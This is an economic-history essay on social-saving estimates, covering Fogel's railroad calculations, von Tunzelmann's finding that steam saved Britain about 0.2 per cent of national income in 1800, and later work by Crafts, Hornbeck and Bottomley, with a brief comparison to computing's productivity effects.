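# Von Tunzelmann's small savings from steam, and what they suggest about AI's economic impact

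## How economists measure what a technology was worth

In *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860* (1978), the economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann calculated that Britain in 1800 could have replaced all its steam engines at a cost of about 0.2 per cent of national income. This figure is a social saving, the extra amount it would have cost to produce a country's actual output in a given year without a particular technology, usually expressed as a share of national income. Writers on artificial intelligence cite the result to argue that a celebrated technology may have only a small or slow effect on the whole economy.

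The economic historian Robert Fogel developed the social saving around 1960 to test a claim about railroads. Economists learned most of what they know about the method's faults from the long argument over his numbers.

### Fogel's railroads

Historians of the 1950s generally believed that the United States could not have grown as it did without the railroad. As evidence, they had Chicago overtaking St. Louis because of its better rail connections, canals closing one after another, and most of the country's freight moving from boats to trains. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, accepted these facts but not the conclusion, because a shift of traffic from water to rail proves only that rail was cheaper for the shipper, not that it was much cheaper.

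His example was a Chicago wheat merchant who makes nine cents on a bushel priced at ninety. If a railroad gets the bushel to market for two cents less than a boat, the merchant's profit rises by 22 per cent, so he and every other merchant have every reason to switch to rail. Yet saving two cents a bushel on all the wheat in that trade came to only about $3.3 million in 1890, when gross national product (GNP, a measure of national income) was about $12 billion.

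Fogel therefore asked how much more it would have cost in 1890 to ship the same goods between the same places without railroads. The imagined economy without the technology is the counterfactual, and the difference in cost is the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a survey of the method, gives the general formula:

Social saving = (old unit cost − new unit cost) × quantity actually produced with the new technology

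If a million people each pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. In a country with a national income of $100 million, that is 2 per cent. Historians usually use prices because records of costs are hard to find.

If wagons had been the only alternative to trains, railroads would have saved America an enormous amount. Moving a ton one mile cost less than a cent by rail and about 25 cents by wagon. Some 12.7 million tons of wheat and corn travelled from the Midwest to the East and South. Fogel took the average distance to be 900 miles, so wagons would have added about $2.9 billion to the cost of shipping. Including livestock and the upkeep of roads, he put the total at $4 billion, more than a third of GNP.

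But all the main Midwestern grain and meat markets stood on navigable water, and freight rates were lower by water than by rail. Fogel then added the costs that the rates did not include.

| Extra cost of shipping Midwestern wheat, corn, beef and pork by water, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Transfers between vessels | 16 |
| Larger stocks of food in the East and South | 48 |
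| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Canal and river works that taxpayers had funded | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

The largest addition is Fogel's estimate of what slow boats and frozen canals would have cost, which earlier writers had treated as decisive objections to water transport. He reasoned that the receiving cities could have coped by storing more food, about half a year's shipments. Those stocks would have been worth some $297 million, and interest at 6 per cent plus storage comes to $48 million a year. The total is then $70 million, about 0.6 per cent of GNP. Even if the railroads had carried everything free, the saving would have been only 1.3 per cent of GNP.

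Fogel's book *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) added the short hauls between farms and their nearest markets. The alternative to a train for these hauls was often a wagon, and carting a crop a long way by wagon could cost several times what the crop was worth. No farmer would have paid that, so Fogel made two estimates. His "alpha" estimate still applies the formula to every shipment. His "beta" estimate assumes that farmers would have given up the land too far from water, and counts the lost value of that land instead. In a review essay, the economic historian Lance Davis puts alpha at 2.8 per cent of GNP and beta at 2.1 per cent, once indirect costs are included.

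Both figures assume only the waterways that existed. Fogel argued that without railroads, Americans would have dug more canals. He used topographical maps to plan 37 of them, totalling 5,000 miles, and checked routes and gradients as a canal engineer would. With these canals and better roads, alpha falls to 1.2 per cent and beta to 1.0. His plans may have been too optimistic. *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (Fogel 1979) reports a calculation by the economic historian Paul David that savings on this scale imply a return of more than 50 per cent a year on the cost of digging. Actual state and private canals earned 1.3 per cent on their construction cost in 1889, though they were by then competing with railroads.

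Finally, Fogel extended his results to all freight, but not passengers, in a way Leunig considers rather crude. The social saving came to at most 4.7 per cent of GNP in 1890, but would have been over 30 per cent if wagons had been the only alternative to railroads. As Davis restates the book's conclusion, Americans without railroads would have taken until 31 March 1890 to reach the income per head they had on 1 January.

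Wide use is therefore poor evidence that a technology is worth a great deal, because its value depends on how it compares with the next best option. Albert Fishlow, who studied American railroads before the Civil War, found that the busy trunk lines supplied only 8 per cent of the social saving, because they tended to run where boats already ran. The lines that replaced wagons were more valuable. Estimates of the social saving from railroads in Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, run from about 20 to 40 per cent of national income. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?*, an essay on teaching Fogel's paper to business students, draws the same lesson about any product said to change the world.

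None of these percentages is precise. Fishlow's estimate for 1890 was about double Fogel's, even though Leunig regards both men as careful researchers who made defensible choices.

### Errors in both directions

The formula multiplies the fall in cost by the quantity that people bought at the new, low price. This assumes that they would have bought just as much at the old price, or, in economists' terms, that the price elasticity of demand is zero. That is realistic for plaster casts, which people buy when they break a limb. But people buy less of most goods when the price is higher, and the social saving then overstates the gain.

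The standard measure of the gain is consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a good beyond what they pay for it. For the good whose price fell from $10 to $8, suppose only 600,000 of the million buyers would have paid $10. Those 600,000 gain $2 each. The other 400,000 value the good at between $8 and $10, so they gain about $1 each on average. Consumer surplus rises by $1.6 million, not $2 million.

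The gap grows as the price falls further. Leunig calculates it for an elasticity of −1, at which total spending on the good stays the same when its price changes. The gain in consumer surplus is 95 per cent of the social saving when the price falls by 10 per cent, 69 per cent when it halves, and 26 per cent when it falls to a tenth. (If *r* is the old price divided by the new, the gain as a share of the social saving is ln *r* / (*r* − 1).) More elastic demand widens the gap. James Foreman-Peck estimated that by 1865 railways had cut the price of passenger travel in England and Wales to an eighth of the stagecoach price, with an elasticity of −1.3. On those figures the social saving is 4.5 times the true gain. So the formula is nearly right for small improvements to familiar goods but can greatly overstate the gain from dramatic inventions.

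This did not damage Fogel's argument, because he wanted an upper bound. If a technology's estimated benefit is small even assuming that nobody would have cut back without it, a more realistic assumption can only make the estimate smaller. An elasticity of −1 would lower his agricultural estimate by 28 per cent.

Other errors can push the estimate up or down. Fogel assumed that boats would have charged the same rates while carrying the railroads' traffic as well. Longinotti (2012), in *Going Beyond Social Savings*, disputes this for Britain, where in 1905 the waterways carried 40 million tons and the railways 460 million. The canals could not have absorbed that load without large price rises, so a calculation at the old prices understates the railways' value. (Longinotti still concludes that British industry could have developed without them, mostly on the coast.) On the other hand, a country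 without railways might have built bigger canals and better boats, making water transport cheaper than the records suggest.

The omissions mostly make the social saving too small. Like total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined, the formula covers the work that the technology does directly. Doing the same work with fewer resources raises TFP by definition, and the social saving as a share of national income equals the rise in an industry's TFP multiplied by that industry's share of the economy. A 20 per cent rise in an industry that makes up 5 per cent of GDP is therefore worth 1 per cent of GDP. Neither calculation includes spillovers, the productivity gains that a technology causes elsewhere, beyond its own cost savings. Spillovers should matter most for a general-purpose technology, which has many uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions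 in the industries that adopt it.

David made a version of this objection in 1969. Cheap transport lets a factory sell over a wider area and so produce more. If its unit costs fall as it grows, the railroad has also made the factory's products cheaper, a benefit that freight bills don't include. David suggested that such benefits could be ten times the social saving. Leunig replies that David named no industry in which this happened, let alone measured the effect, but he accepts the principle and offers his own example. By 1897 the Sears mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages, and a business of that size needed quick, reliable delivery across the country. Nicholas Crafts and Abay Mulatu found less support for David in a related effect. The gains British firms made by clustering together as transport became cheaper were small in 1911.

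The method also leaves out structural change. Because it holds the pattern of production fixed, it cannot show whether railroads helped move a country from farming into industry, a shift that many historians consider the more remarkable event of the nineteenth century.

### Two later estimates for American railroads

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) used land values to measure what railroads were worth, where Fogel had compared freight costs. They mapped railroads and waterways and found the cheapest route between every pair of counties. From these shipping costs they calculated each county's "market access", which is roughly the population of all other counties, with each one counting for less the more it costs to ship goods there. They used this measure instead of comparing counties with and without track because by 1890 railroads ran almost everywhere,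 and a new line in one county affected trade in many others. They then estimated how much farmland gained in value as market access improved between 1870 and 1890, and used the result to work out what removing the railroads would have done.

Without railways, farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value, and extra canals or better country roads would have recovered little of that. The annual loss equals 3.2 per cent of GNP. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, compares this with Fogel's 2.7 per cent, which matches the sum of his 0.6 per cent for long hauls of farm goods and the beta estimate of 2.1 per cent for short ones. The two very different methods gave nearly the same total loss, but different results for canals.

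Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, kept market access but dropped both earlier studies' assumption that businesses everywhere were already using labour, materials and capital up to the point where the last dollar spent on them brought in one dollar. In the manufacturing censuses of 1860 to 1880, they found that spending on inputs averaged only about 80 per cent of revenue. They take this as a sign that high mark-ups, difficulty in borrowing and other obstacles kept production too small. They estimate that an extra dollar's worth of output used about 87 cents of inputs. The other 13 cents was a gain from expansion that does not show up in freight costs or land values.

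The new estimate is so much larger because railroads brought about a great deal of expansion. They led businesses in the counties they reached to produce more, but did little to improve technique. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that without railroads, national productivity in 1890 would have been 26.7 per cent lower, a loss worth 26.7 per cent of GDP. They define productivity broadly, as the value of output minus the cost of inputs.

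Most of the 26.7 per cent depends on a large fall in population. In the main scenario, population falls by 66 per cent, which keeps the remaining workers as well off as they really were in 1890. If population stays fixed, the productivity loss is 5.5 per cent, and adding Fogel's 2.7 per cent for transport costs brings the total to about three times his estimate. Workers' living standards also fall by about a third in that scenario, as people crowd into fewer places and goods become more expensive. In an intermediate case, with a population one third smaller, the productivity loss is 14 per cent.

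If they are right, Fogel's estimate is no longer an upper limit. He could treat zero elasticity of demand as an assumption generous to the railroads because, by his reckoning, any activity that people gave up without them was barely worth its cost. When an activity is worth more than it costs, giving it up is a further loss, and that loss grows as demand responds more strongly to price. His canals would also have made good only 12 per cent of the damage.

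The result depends on the measured gap between what inputs cost and what they bring in. With no gap, the additional loss is zero. If the gap existed only in manufacturing and not in farming, the 26.7 per cent figure would fall to 16.5 per cent. But the result does not require an unusually wide gap. Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the gap in American manufacturing in 1997 at around 30 cents per dollar of output, more than twice the nineteenth-century average.

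## Von Tunzelmann's estimate for steam in 1800

Historians long saw the steam engine as central to Britain's industrialization, a belief much like the one Fogel tested about American railroads. Bruland and Smith (2013), in *Assessing the role of steam power in the first industrial revolution*, trace it to Arnold Toynbee, who wrote in 1884 that the power loom and the steam engine had shattered the old system of making goods at home. T. S. Ashton, in 1948, called the engine "the pivot on which industry swung into the modern age". David Landes (1969) treated it as one part of a wider change, in which machines also replaced human skill and minerals replaced wood and other organic materials. Walt Rostow tied growth most closely to the engine. He dated Britain's "take-off" to 1783–1802, when James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton were selling Watt's engine, and he thought that cheaper power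 had quickly transformed many industries. The belief is still common. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), a summary of work by the economic historian Robert Allen, calls the engine the most revolutionary invention of the Industrial Revolution.

Steam could have done all this eventually and still mattered little in Watt's lifetime. Von Tunzelmann set out to measure how much it mattered, and when. He calculated what Britain would have lost in 1800 without steam, then searched the history of the textile industry for benefits that a cost comparison would miss.

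### The Newcomen and Watt engines

Thomas Newcomen's engine, which came into use in the 1710s, ran on air pressure. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed a piston down into the partial vacuum. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, and the other end lifted a pump rod. The engine was sturdy and fairly simple, but every stroke chilled the cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to reheat it. It burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Most of the early engines were used at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing, and at metal mines rich enough to pay for the coal.

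Watt's engine, which he patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts its coal consumption at 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour. In the 1780s Watt and others also found ways to turn the up-and-down stroke into a fairly steady rotation, so engines could drive machinery as well as pumps.

### Two calculations for 1800

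Von Tunzelmann made separate estimates for steam power as a whole and for Watt's contribution to it. For steam as a whole, he supposed that Britain had no steam engines and that other sources of power, chiefly water and wind, did their work. For Watt's contribution, he supposed that Britain kept steam but lost Watt's improvements, so older atmospheric engines had to do the work of some 12,000 horsepower of Watt engines. His assessment covered the "pirate" copies that other makers built without a licence.

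British national income at the time was roughly £230 million a year, which allows a rough conversion of his percentages into money.

| | All steam engines | Watt's improvements |
|---|---|---|
| What does the work instead | Mainly water and wind | Older atmospheric engines |
| Extra cost as a share of national income | about 0.2% | about 0.11% |
| Extra cost in money | about £460,000 | about £250,000 |

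The two amounts overlap, so they cannot be added together.

£250,000 spread over 12,000 horsepower comes to about £21 a year per horsepower. The fuel figures suggest this is about right. An engine running twelve hours a day for 300 days a year would have saved about 28 tons of coal per horsepower by using Watt's design. At 15 shillings a ton, that coal would have cost £21. Coal was cheaper than that on the coalfields and more expensive in London.

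The 0.2 per cent is harder to reconstruct, but a rough check shows why it could hardly have been large. In a Lancashire textile mill, which Crafts uses as his benchmark, steam power cost about £20 per horsepower a year in 1800. The historian John Kanefsky later estimated that engines in England then supplied 35,000 to 40,000 horsepower. At the Lancashire rate, all that power would have cost about £750,000 a year, or a third of one per cent of national income. For the saving from steam to match even the 2.7 per cent of GNP that Fogel found for American farm freight, the substitutes would have had to cost about nine times as much as steam.

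Von Tunzelmann's estimate of the savings is small mainly because there was so little steam power. In Kanefsky's figures, reproduced in *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004), steam supplied about a fifth of the power in use in 1800, mainly in mining and manufacturing. Water supplied 120,000 horsepower, more than three times as much. Steam didn't catch up with water until around 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower.

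Von Tunzelmann called his figure for steam as a whole an upper bound. According to Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, he did so because he had subtracted nothing for the harm that engines did through smoke and fatal accidents. The formula also assumes zero price elasticity, which tends to overstate the savings. But the figure is an upper bound only if the substitutes could have done the engines' work, which Bottomley disputes, and if the count of engines was complete.

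Von Tunzelmann relied on an incomplete count by the historian J. R. Harris, who put the number of engines built in Britain during the eighteenth century at 1,330. Kanefsky and Robey soon raised this to about 2,500. If the saving rises in proportion, it goes from 0.2 per cent of national income to a little under 0.4. This probably overstates the correction, since the engines most likely to be missing from the records were small ones. But replacing more engines with water power would have meant using worse sites, which could have raised the saving per engine. Even at twice the original estimate, steam's direct contribution in 1800 would have been well under one per cent of national income.

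Mines are a weak point in any such estimate. They accounted for nearly half of the engines that Kanefsky and Robey traced, and a mine cannot move to a river. Miners on the Continent had long drained deep workings with water-driven pumps, but Harris argued that the position of the streams and the layout of the workings ruled out water power at many British mines. Where no stream was within reach, the alternatives were wind and animals, which Leunig points out cost considerably more than water.

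### Why water power stayed competitive

Watt's engine used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure, which limited how much fuel it could save. Von Tunzelmann found that the money cost of steam power in Manchester hardly fell between 1800 and the late 1830s. Prices in general fell for much of that time, so steam power became more expensive relative to other things.

Engines could burn less coal by using steam at higher pressure and letting it expand in the cylinder, which gets more work out of it. High pressure alone was not enough. Richard Trevithick's successful high-pressure engines, built around 1800 without a condenser, were compact and cheaper to install, but they burned about 25 per cent more coal than Watt's, according to *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*.

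Engineers in Cornwall made the combination work. The tin and copper mines there flooded badly, and their coal had to come by sea from Wales. From 1811 the mine owners paid for a monthly report on each engine's "duty", the pounds of water it raised one foot per bushel of coal. Everyone could see which designs did best and copy them. By the late 1820s the best engines had passed a duty of 80 million, more than double that of the best Watt engines.

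Many engineers outside Cornwall did not believe the Cornish results, which no theory of heat could yet explain. In 1838 G. H. Palmer argued in the *Transactions of the Institution of Civil Engineers* that the laws of nature limited any steam engine to 44 million. That same year a London waterworks installed its first Cornish engine, but only on condition that the supplier pay a penalty if the engine averaged less than 90 million over twelve months. Coal cost more in London than in Cornwall, so London's delay in adopting the engines had little to do with cheap fuel.

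Mill owners had better reasons to wait. Expanding the steam saved less fuel in an engine that turned machinery than in one that pumped water, and spinning needed smooth motion. High-pressure engines also needed strong, reliable boilers. Crafts, following von Tunzelmann, argues that these engines made economic sense in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. With high-pressure steam, coal consumption fell to about 5 pounds per horsepower-hour by mid-century.

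More recent work on costs supports this chronology. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, a conference paper covering 1800 to 1870, adds up interest, depreciation, repairs, wages and fuel for the leading makes of engine. Boulton and Watt's engines and those of a close rival, Fenton, Murray and Wood, cost about £24 to £25 per horsepower a year. By the 1840s, compound engines, which expand the same steam in more than one cylinder, cost just under £15. Water remained the cheapest source of power throughout the century, but by the 1840s the difference was trivial, and a manufacturer could put a steam engine where there was no suitable river.

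The value of that freedom depends on whether the rivers still had power to spare. Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British “Cottonopolis”*, estimated the power available along rivers across mainland Britain, using detailed terrain data and the dry climate of the period. They compared it with the water power that textile mills reported to factory inspectors in 1838. The mills used no more than 14 per cent of the available power in any county, and less than 2 per cent in most. Nationally, the rivers could also have supplied the power that the mills got from steam.

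The position was very different around Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, where mills used about 26 per cent of the available power in the Mersey basin and 40 per cent on the River Irwell. Estimates for some of the Irwell's tributaries run from 41 to 153 per cent. A figure above 100 means that the mills' wheels, all working at once, would have needed more power than the river could supply. Developing a river further becomes much more expensive once mills use somewhere between about 24 and 40 per cent of its power. These percentages assume that mills turned 40 per cent of the water's energy into useful power. If the wheels were perfectly efficient, the Irwell's figure would drop to 15 per cent, though one tributary, the Spodden, would still reach 57 per cent.

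The national result supports von Tunzelmann's calculation, because Britain had plenty of water power to replace the engines of 1800. The shortage that Jonell and colleagues measured came nearly four decades later, after the cotton industry had grown enormously. But a cotton mill owner in Manchester could not use a river in Wales without leaving his workers, suppliers and markets. An estimate of the savings from steam that uses the cost of a good water site will therefore be too low for the places where mill owners most wanted steam, and the error grows after 1800.

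Some mill owners used steam engines to pump water back to the wheel or mill pond so that it could be used again. At least 213 engines in various industries were doing this by the start of the nineteenth century. Of the 64 known to have done so at cotton mills, 24 were in the upper Mersey basin. A mill with such an engine could keep running in a dry summer, which mattered more once Parliament began to restrict working hours, because owners could no longer make up lost time so easily.

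### What von Tunzelmann said about 1830 to 1860

The title of von Tunzelmann's book runs to 1860, but he made a full calculation of the social saving only for 1800 because he lacked the data for later years. To estimate the power installed in 1838, for example, he took the 59,800 horsepower that inspectors had recorded in textile mills and assumed that it was a quarter of the national total. He acknowledged that the evidence was sketchy.

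Von Tunzelmann tentatively expected the social saving to be higher in 1830 or 1850 than in 1800, but still close to zero, because steam remained fairly expensive into the 1840s. Nuvolari's statement that von Tunzelmann's exercise shows only minor direct savings up to the 1830s therefore rests on a calculation for 1800 and informed judgement for the later years.

Von Tunzelmann had firmer evidence on spillovers. Cheap or steady power might have led inventors to design better machines, so he searched the development of textile technology for such links. He also considered whether steam improved the quality of cotton yarn and how much demand engine-building created for iron.

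Von Tunzelmann found very little connection between steam power and textile inventions before the 1840s. Crafts reports that all the major advances in textile machinery were first developed for other forms of power. Steam engines later drove many of these machines, but the inventions did not depend on them. Von Tunzelmann described the links up to 1847 as "minor foreshadowings". From the 1840s he could connect the spread of some automatic machines to the falling cost of steam power. This partly answers the objection that a social saving leaves out spillovers, at least for the industry where early steam was most likely to have produced them, but it does not put a value on the later spillovers.

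Leunig accepts von Tunzelmann's work for 1800 but doubts that the saving stayed at 0.2 per cent of national income later in the century. More engines came into use, their running costs fell faster than those of the alternatives, and eventually there was too much steam power for water to replace. He also finds it odd that a similar method values turnpikes, the toll roads of the period, at 1.65 per cent in 1815, about eight times the figure for steam. Steam was still early in its spread in 1800, which explains part of the gap.

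Nuvolari, whose thesis von Tunzelmann co-supervised, takes the result as evidence about when steam became important. In his account, British industry first grew on water, wind and muscle, and steam changed the country's energy supply only later, gathering pace from the second quarter of the nineteenth century. He regards that change as critical to the rise in living standards over the last two centuries. Von Tunzelmann's estimate is evidence against Rostow's dates, but it doesn't show how much steam was worth once British industry depended on it.

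## Steam's contribution to British growth up to 1910

Von Tunzelmann lacked the data to extend his calculation past 1800. In the 2004 *Economic Journal* version of his paper, Crafts estimated how much steam added to British growth in each period from 1760 to 1910. He combined Kanefsky's counts of horsepower with figures for what steam power cost its users.

| | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
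|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (power), 1910 (cost) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

The costs are not adjusted for inflation and are for a Lancashire textile mill, except the 1760 figure, which is for a Newcomen engine at a mine. Steam power grew more than twelvefold between 1830 and 1870, while its cost fell by three fifths. Even so, almost half the steam power in 1870 was in mining and cotton.

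### From a saving to a growth rate

Growth accounting divides economic growth into parts due to labour, capital and TFP. Crafts used a version that the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had applied to computers, in which the new technology counts as a separate kind of capital. The technology can then raise output per worker in two ways. Workers may have more of the equipment (capital deepening), or the equipment may do the same work at a lower cost (TFP growth).

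Steam's contribution per year = (steam's share of national income × yearly growth in steam power per worker) + (saving from cheaper steam power as a share of GDP ÷ number of years)

Steam's income share is the part of national income that engine owners earned from their engines. Growth accounting multiplies the growth of steam horsepower per worker by this share because, in a competitive economy, a type of capital earns roughly what it adds to output. From 1870 to 1910 the share was 2.2 per cent and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, so capital deepening added about 0.09 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker.

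Crafts used the social saving to estimate the TFP part. In 1900 prices, one horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. The saving of £3.9 on each of 9.659 million horsepower comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year. Stationary engines, fixed in one place such as a mill or mine, therefore contributed 0.14 percentage points a year in all.

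The calculation overstates the saving from steam, as Fogel's did for railroads, because it assumes that users would have bought as much horsepower at the 1870 price as they did in 1910. Von Tunzelmann compared steam with water and wind, while Crafts compared steam power at one date with steam power at an earlier one. Crafts's saving for 1800–30 is only 0.02 per cent of GDP because steam power hardly became any cheaper in those years, not because steam was worth less in 1830 than in 1800. He assumed that the only progress in that period came from the Cornish engines, which by the early 1830s were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year.

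### When steam mattered most

For railways, Crafts reworked earlier studies by Gary Hawke and James Foreman-Peck into the same form. The published paper also includes steamships, which Crafts had left out of the previous year's working paper.

| Percentage points a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Engines and railways | With steamships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
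| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed close to nothing to growth during the decades that Rostow called the take-off. Its contribution became substantial only after 1830, and until 1870 most of it came from railways. Investors built the main lines so quickly that railway capital equalled 30 per cent of GDP by 1855. Between 1850 and 1870 the railways' total factor productivity grew by 3.5 per cent a year. Railways produced about 4 per cent of national output, so their productivity growth alone added 0.14 percentage points a year to national growth.

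Steamships came later because the early ones burned so much coal that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 a steamer could not profitably sail much more than 3,500 miles. By the 1890s engines needed far less coal and cheap steel had made hulls lighter, so steamers could trade between Britain and the Far East.

Crafts calls the effect of stationary engines "always quite modest" and concludes that steam's total contribution was never large enough to dominate British growth. But growth was slow at the time. His growth accounts imply that output per worker rose by only about 1.15 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873, so steam at its peak supplied roughly a third of the growth. Over the eighty years from 1830, his figures for engines, railways and ships add up to a gain of about a quarter in output per worker.

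How much of this Britain owed to steam depends on what investors would otherwise have done with their money. Fogel argued that they would have earned a normal return on something else, so only the TFP part is a real gain. By that rule, steam's peak contribution falls from 0.41 points a year to 0.21. Crafts's figures measure how much of the actual growth came through steam, not how much slower growth would have been without it, which he says is much harder to work out.

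Steam contributed more to British industrial productivity growth after 1870 than before. Crafts found that growth in steam power per worker added 0.18 percentage points a year to industrial productivity growth in 1830–70 and 0.39 points in 1870–1910. Industrial output per worker was growing at only 0.8 per cent a year in the later period, so steam accounted for nearly half of the growth in the sector where engines were used, decades after the Industrial Revolution. Crafts therefore rejects the suggestion, made by some economists, that British growth slackened after 1870 because industry had exhausted the possibilities of steam and electricity was not yet ready.

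### The comparison with computers

By the same method, information and communications technology (computers, software and telecommunications equipment) added 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth in 1974–90, more than steam ever added in Britain. The technology's contribution reached 1.79 points a year during the boom of the late 1990s.

Part of the gap between steam's best period and the early computer age comes from how American statisticians measure computer prices. They adjust for quality, so a machine that costs the same but runs twice as fast counts as a large price cut. Crafts estimates that this adjustment raises each of the two parts of the computer figure by a little less than 0.1 points. Without it, computing's 0.68 would be about 0.5, not far above steam's 0.41. He also warned in 2004 that it was too early to say which technology would have the larger total effect,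 since nobody knew how long the gains from computing would last.

Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine. The equivalent delay for electricity in America was about 40 years from the first commercial power stations. Crafts attributes steam's longer delay to the primitive science of the time, which made engineers slow to see what steam could do. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thought computers had affected productivity quite quickly compared with steam, and that the real puzzle was why people had expected so much of them so soon. It took until the third quarter of the nineteenth century for engines, railways and steamships together to make up as large a share of Britain's capital as computing did of America's in the 1980s.

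The delay is 80 years only if it is counted from Watt's patent. Newcomen's engines were in use half a century earlier, and counting from them would make the delay much longer. The delay is short if the railway is treated as a new invention rather than a late use of the steam engine. The first major steam railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth over the next two decades.

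### Spillovers after 1850

None of these figures includes spillovers, which David had criticized Fogel for omitting. Crafts thinks they were negligible before 1850. Von Tunzelmann had found few in textiles, and railways did little to change where industry settled, because canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow. Crafts thinks spillovers may have been much more important after 1850. Adding them would strengthen his conclusion that steam's effect came late, but would also increase the effect by an unknown amount.

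His main example is the Corliss engine, an American design that reached Britain in 1861. Its valves saved fuel and kept machinery turning evenly when the load changed suddenly. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2001), in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, argue that it let American manufacturers move from riverbanks to cities, where they were close to workers, suppliers and customers. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg matched a list of customers that George Corliss gave Congress in 1869, when he applied to extend his patents, with records of more than 4,000 water-power sites in the north-eastern states. Counties with more Corliss engines in 1870 gained more population over the next thirty years, after allowing for other differences between them, but counties with more water power did not.

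This is a correlation, and manufacturers may have put the engines in towns that were going to grow anyway. The economic historian Sukkoo Kim argues that steam's effect on the growth of American cities was small. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg also looked for inventions in other industries that the Corliss engine had prompted, and found no conclusive evidence of any. They still maintain that cost savings are the wrong test of a general-purpose technology. In their view, an engine only slightly cheaper than a waterwheel could transform an economy if it led manufacturers to reorganize their work.

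There is better evidence that steam changed work inside the factory. In the 1890s the US Department of Labor compared ways of making a plough. Two men with hand tools needed 118 hours of labour, while a factory needed less than four. The factory divided the job into 97 tasks among 52 workers and used steam power to help with 72 of them. Much of the gain came from specialization, so a comparison of power costs would not include it.

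In *Steam power, establishment size, and labor productivity growth*, Atack, Bateman and Margo (2007) measured such effects using census records of some 20,000 American manufacturing businesses from 1850 to 1880. They compared businesses of the same size, industry and location that used steam, water or neither. In factories, which they define as businesses with at least 16 workers, output per worker rose by 37 per cent over the thirty years. They calculate that it would have risen by 28 per cent if steam had spread no further than in 1850. The spread of steam explains a quarter of the growth, or 41 per cent if the extra capital that came with it is included. In smaller workshops it explains about a tenth.

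Owners who chose steam may have run better businesses in other ways, which would make these estimates too high. But Atack and colleagues hold the size of each business fixed, so their estimates leave out any gain from steam making businesses larger. Manufacturing was also a fairly small part of the American economy, and they do not claim that steam dramatically changed overall growth.

### A new count of engines

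Bottomley criticized the figures for British horsepower in a paper published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. For the middle of the nineteenth century, Kanefsky and Crafts had relied heavily on reports by government factory inspectors, whose main job was to enforce the laws on women's and children's work. Until 1860 the reports covered only textile mills. The 1870 return was much broader, but it still left out flour mills, mines and many workplaces that employed only men, and just eight English counties claimed to have completed it.

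Kanefsky tried to allow for the gaps, but Bottomley argues that he allowed for too little, since even a supposedly complete return had serious errors. Inspectors listed three silk mills in Suffolk, while an 1869 trade directory lists fourteen. They also recorded 47 horsepower in Suffolk's foundries but 234 in Ipswich's, even though Ipswich is in Suffolk.

Bottomley therefore made his own census of Suffolk's stationary engines, using newspapers, tax records, directories and the production registers of two local engine makers. For 1870 he found 305 engines with 5,186 indicated horsepower in use, compared with 1,792 horsepower in the official return. Part of this gap reflects work the inspectors were never meant to cover, such as flour milling. In the industries they did cover, he found 3,643 horsepower, about twice the official figure.

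Indicated horsepower is measured engine power. Most records give only the older "nominal" rating, which engineers calculated from the size of the cylinder. This rating increasingly understated an engine's power as steam pressures rose. One Suffolk fertilizer company had engines with a nominal rating of 217 horsepower that produced more than 600. Bottomley had to convert many of the ratings himself, multiplying them by 1.5 for most engines built before 1850 and by up to 3.5 for those of the 1860s. His total is still 4,627 with lower multipliers for the later engines.

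He then extended the result to the whole United Kingdom by assuming that inspectors everywhere had missed the same proportion of manufacturing power as in Suffolk. He kept Kanefsky's figures for mines. This gives 3.3 million horsepower of installed steam capacity in 1870, 60 per cent more than Kanefsky's 2.07 million. Neither figure includes the portable engines that farmers hired or moved around their land. Bottomley's very rough estimate for all the steam power used in British farming, portable and fixed, is 560,000 horsepower.

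Omissions in rural Suffolk are a doubtful guide to those in Lancashire, because inspectors had been visiting cotton mills since the 1830s and were less likely to overlook a huge mill than a small-town brewery. Bottomley replies that omissions elsewhere were probably worse, since the Suffolk inspector was unusually diligent and Bottomley's own census errs on the low side. A similar count in an industrial county would test this, but Yorkshire alone would involve tens of thousands of engines.

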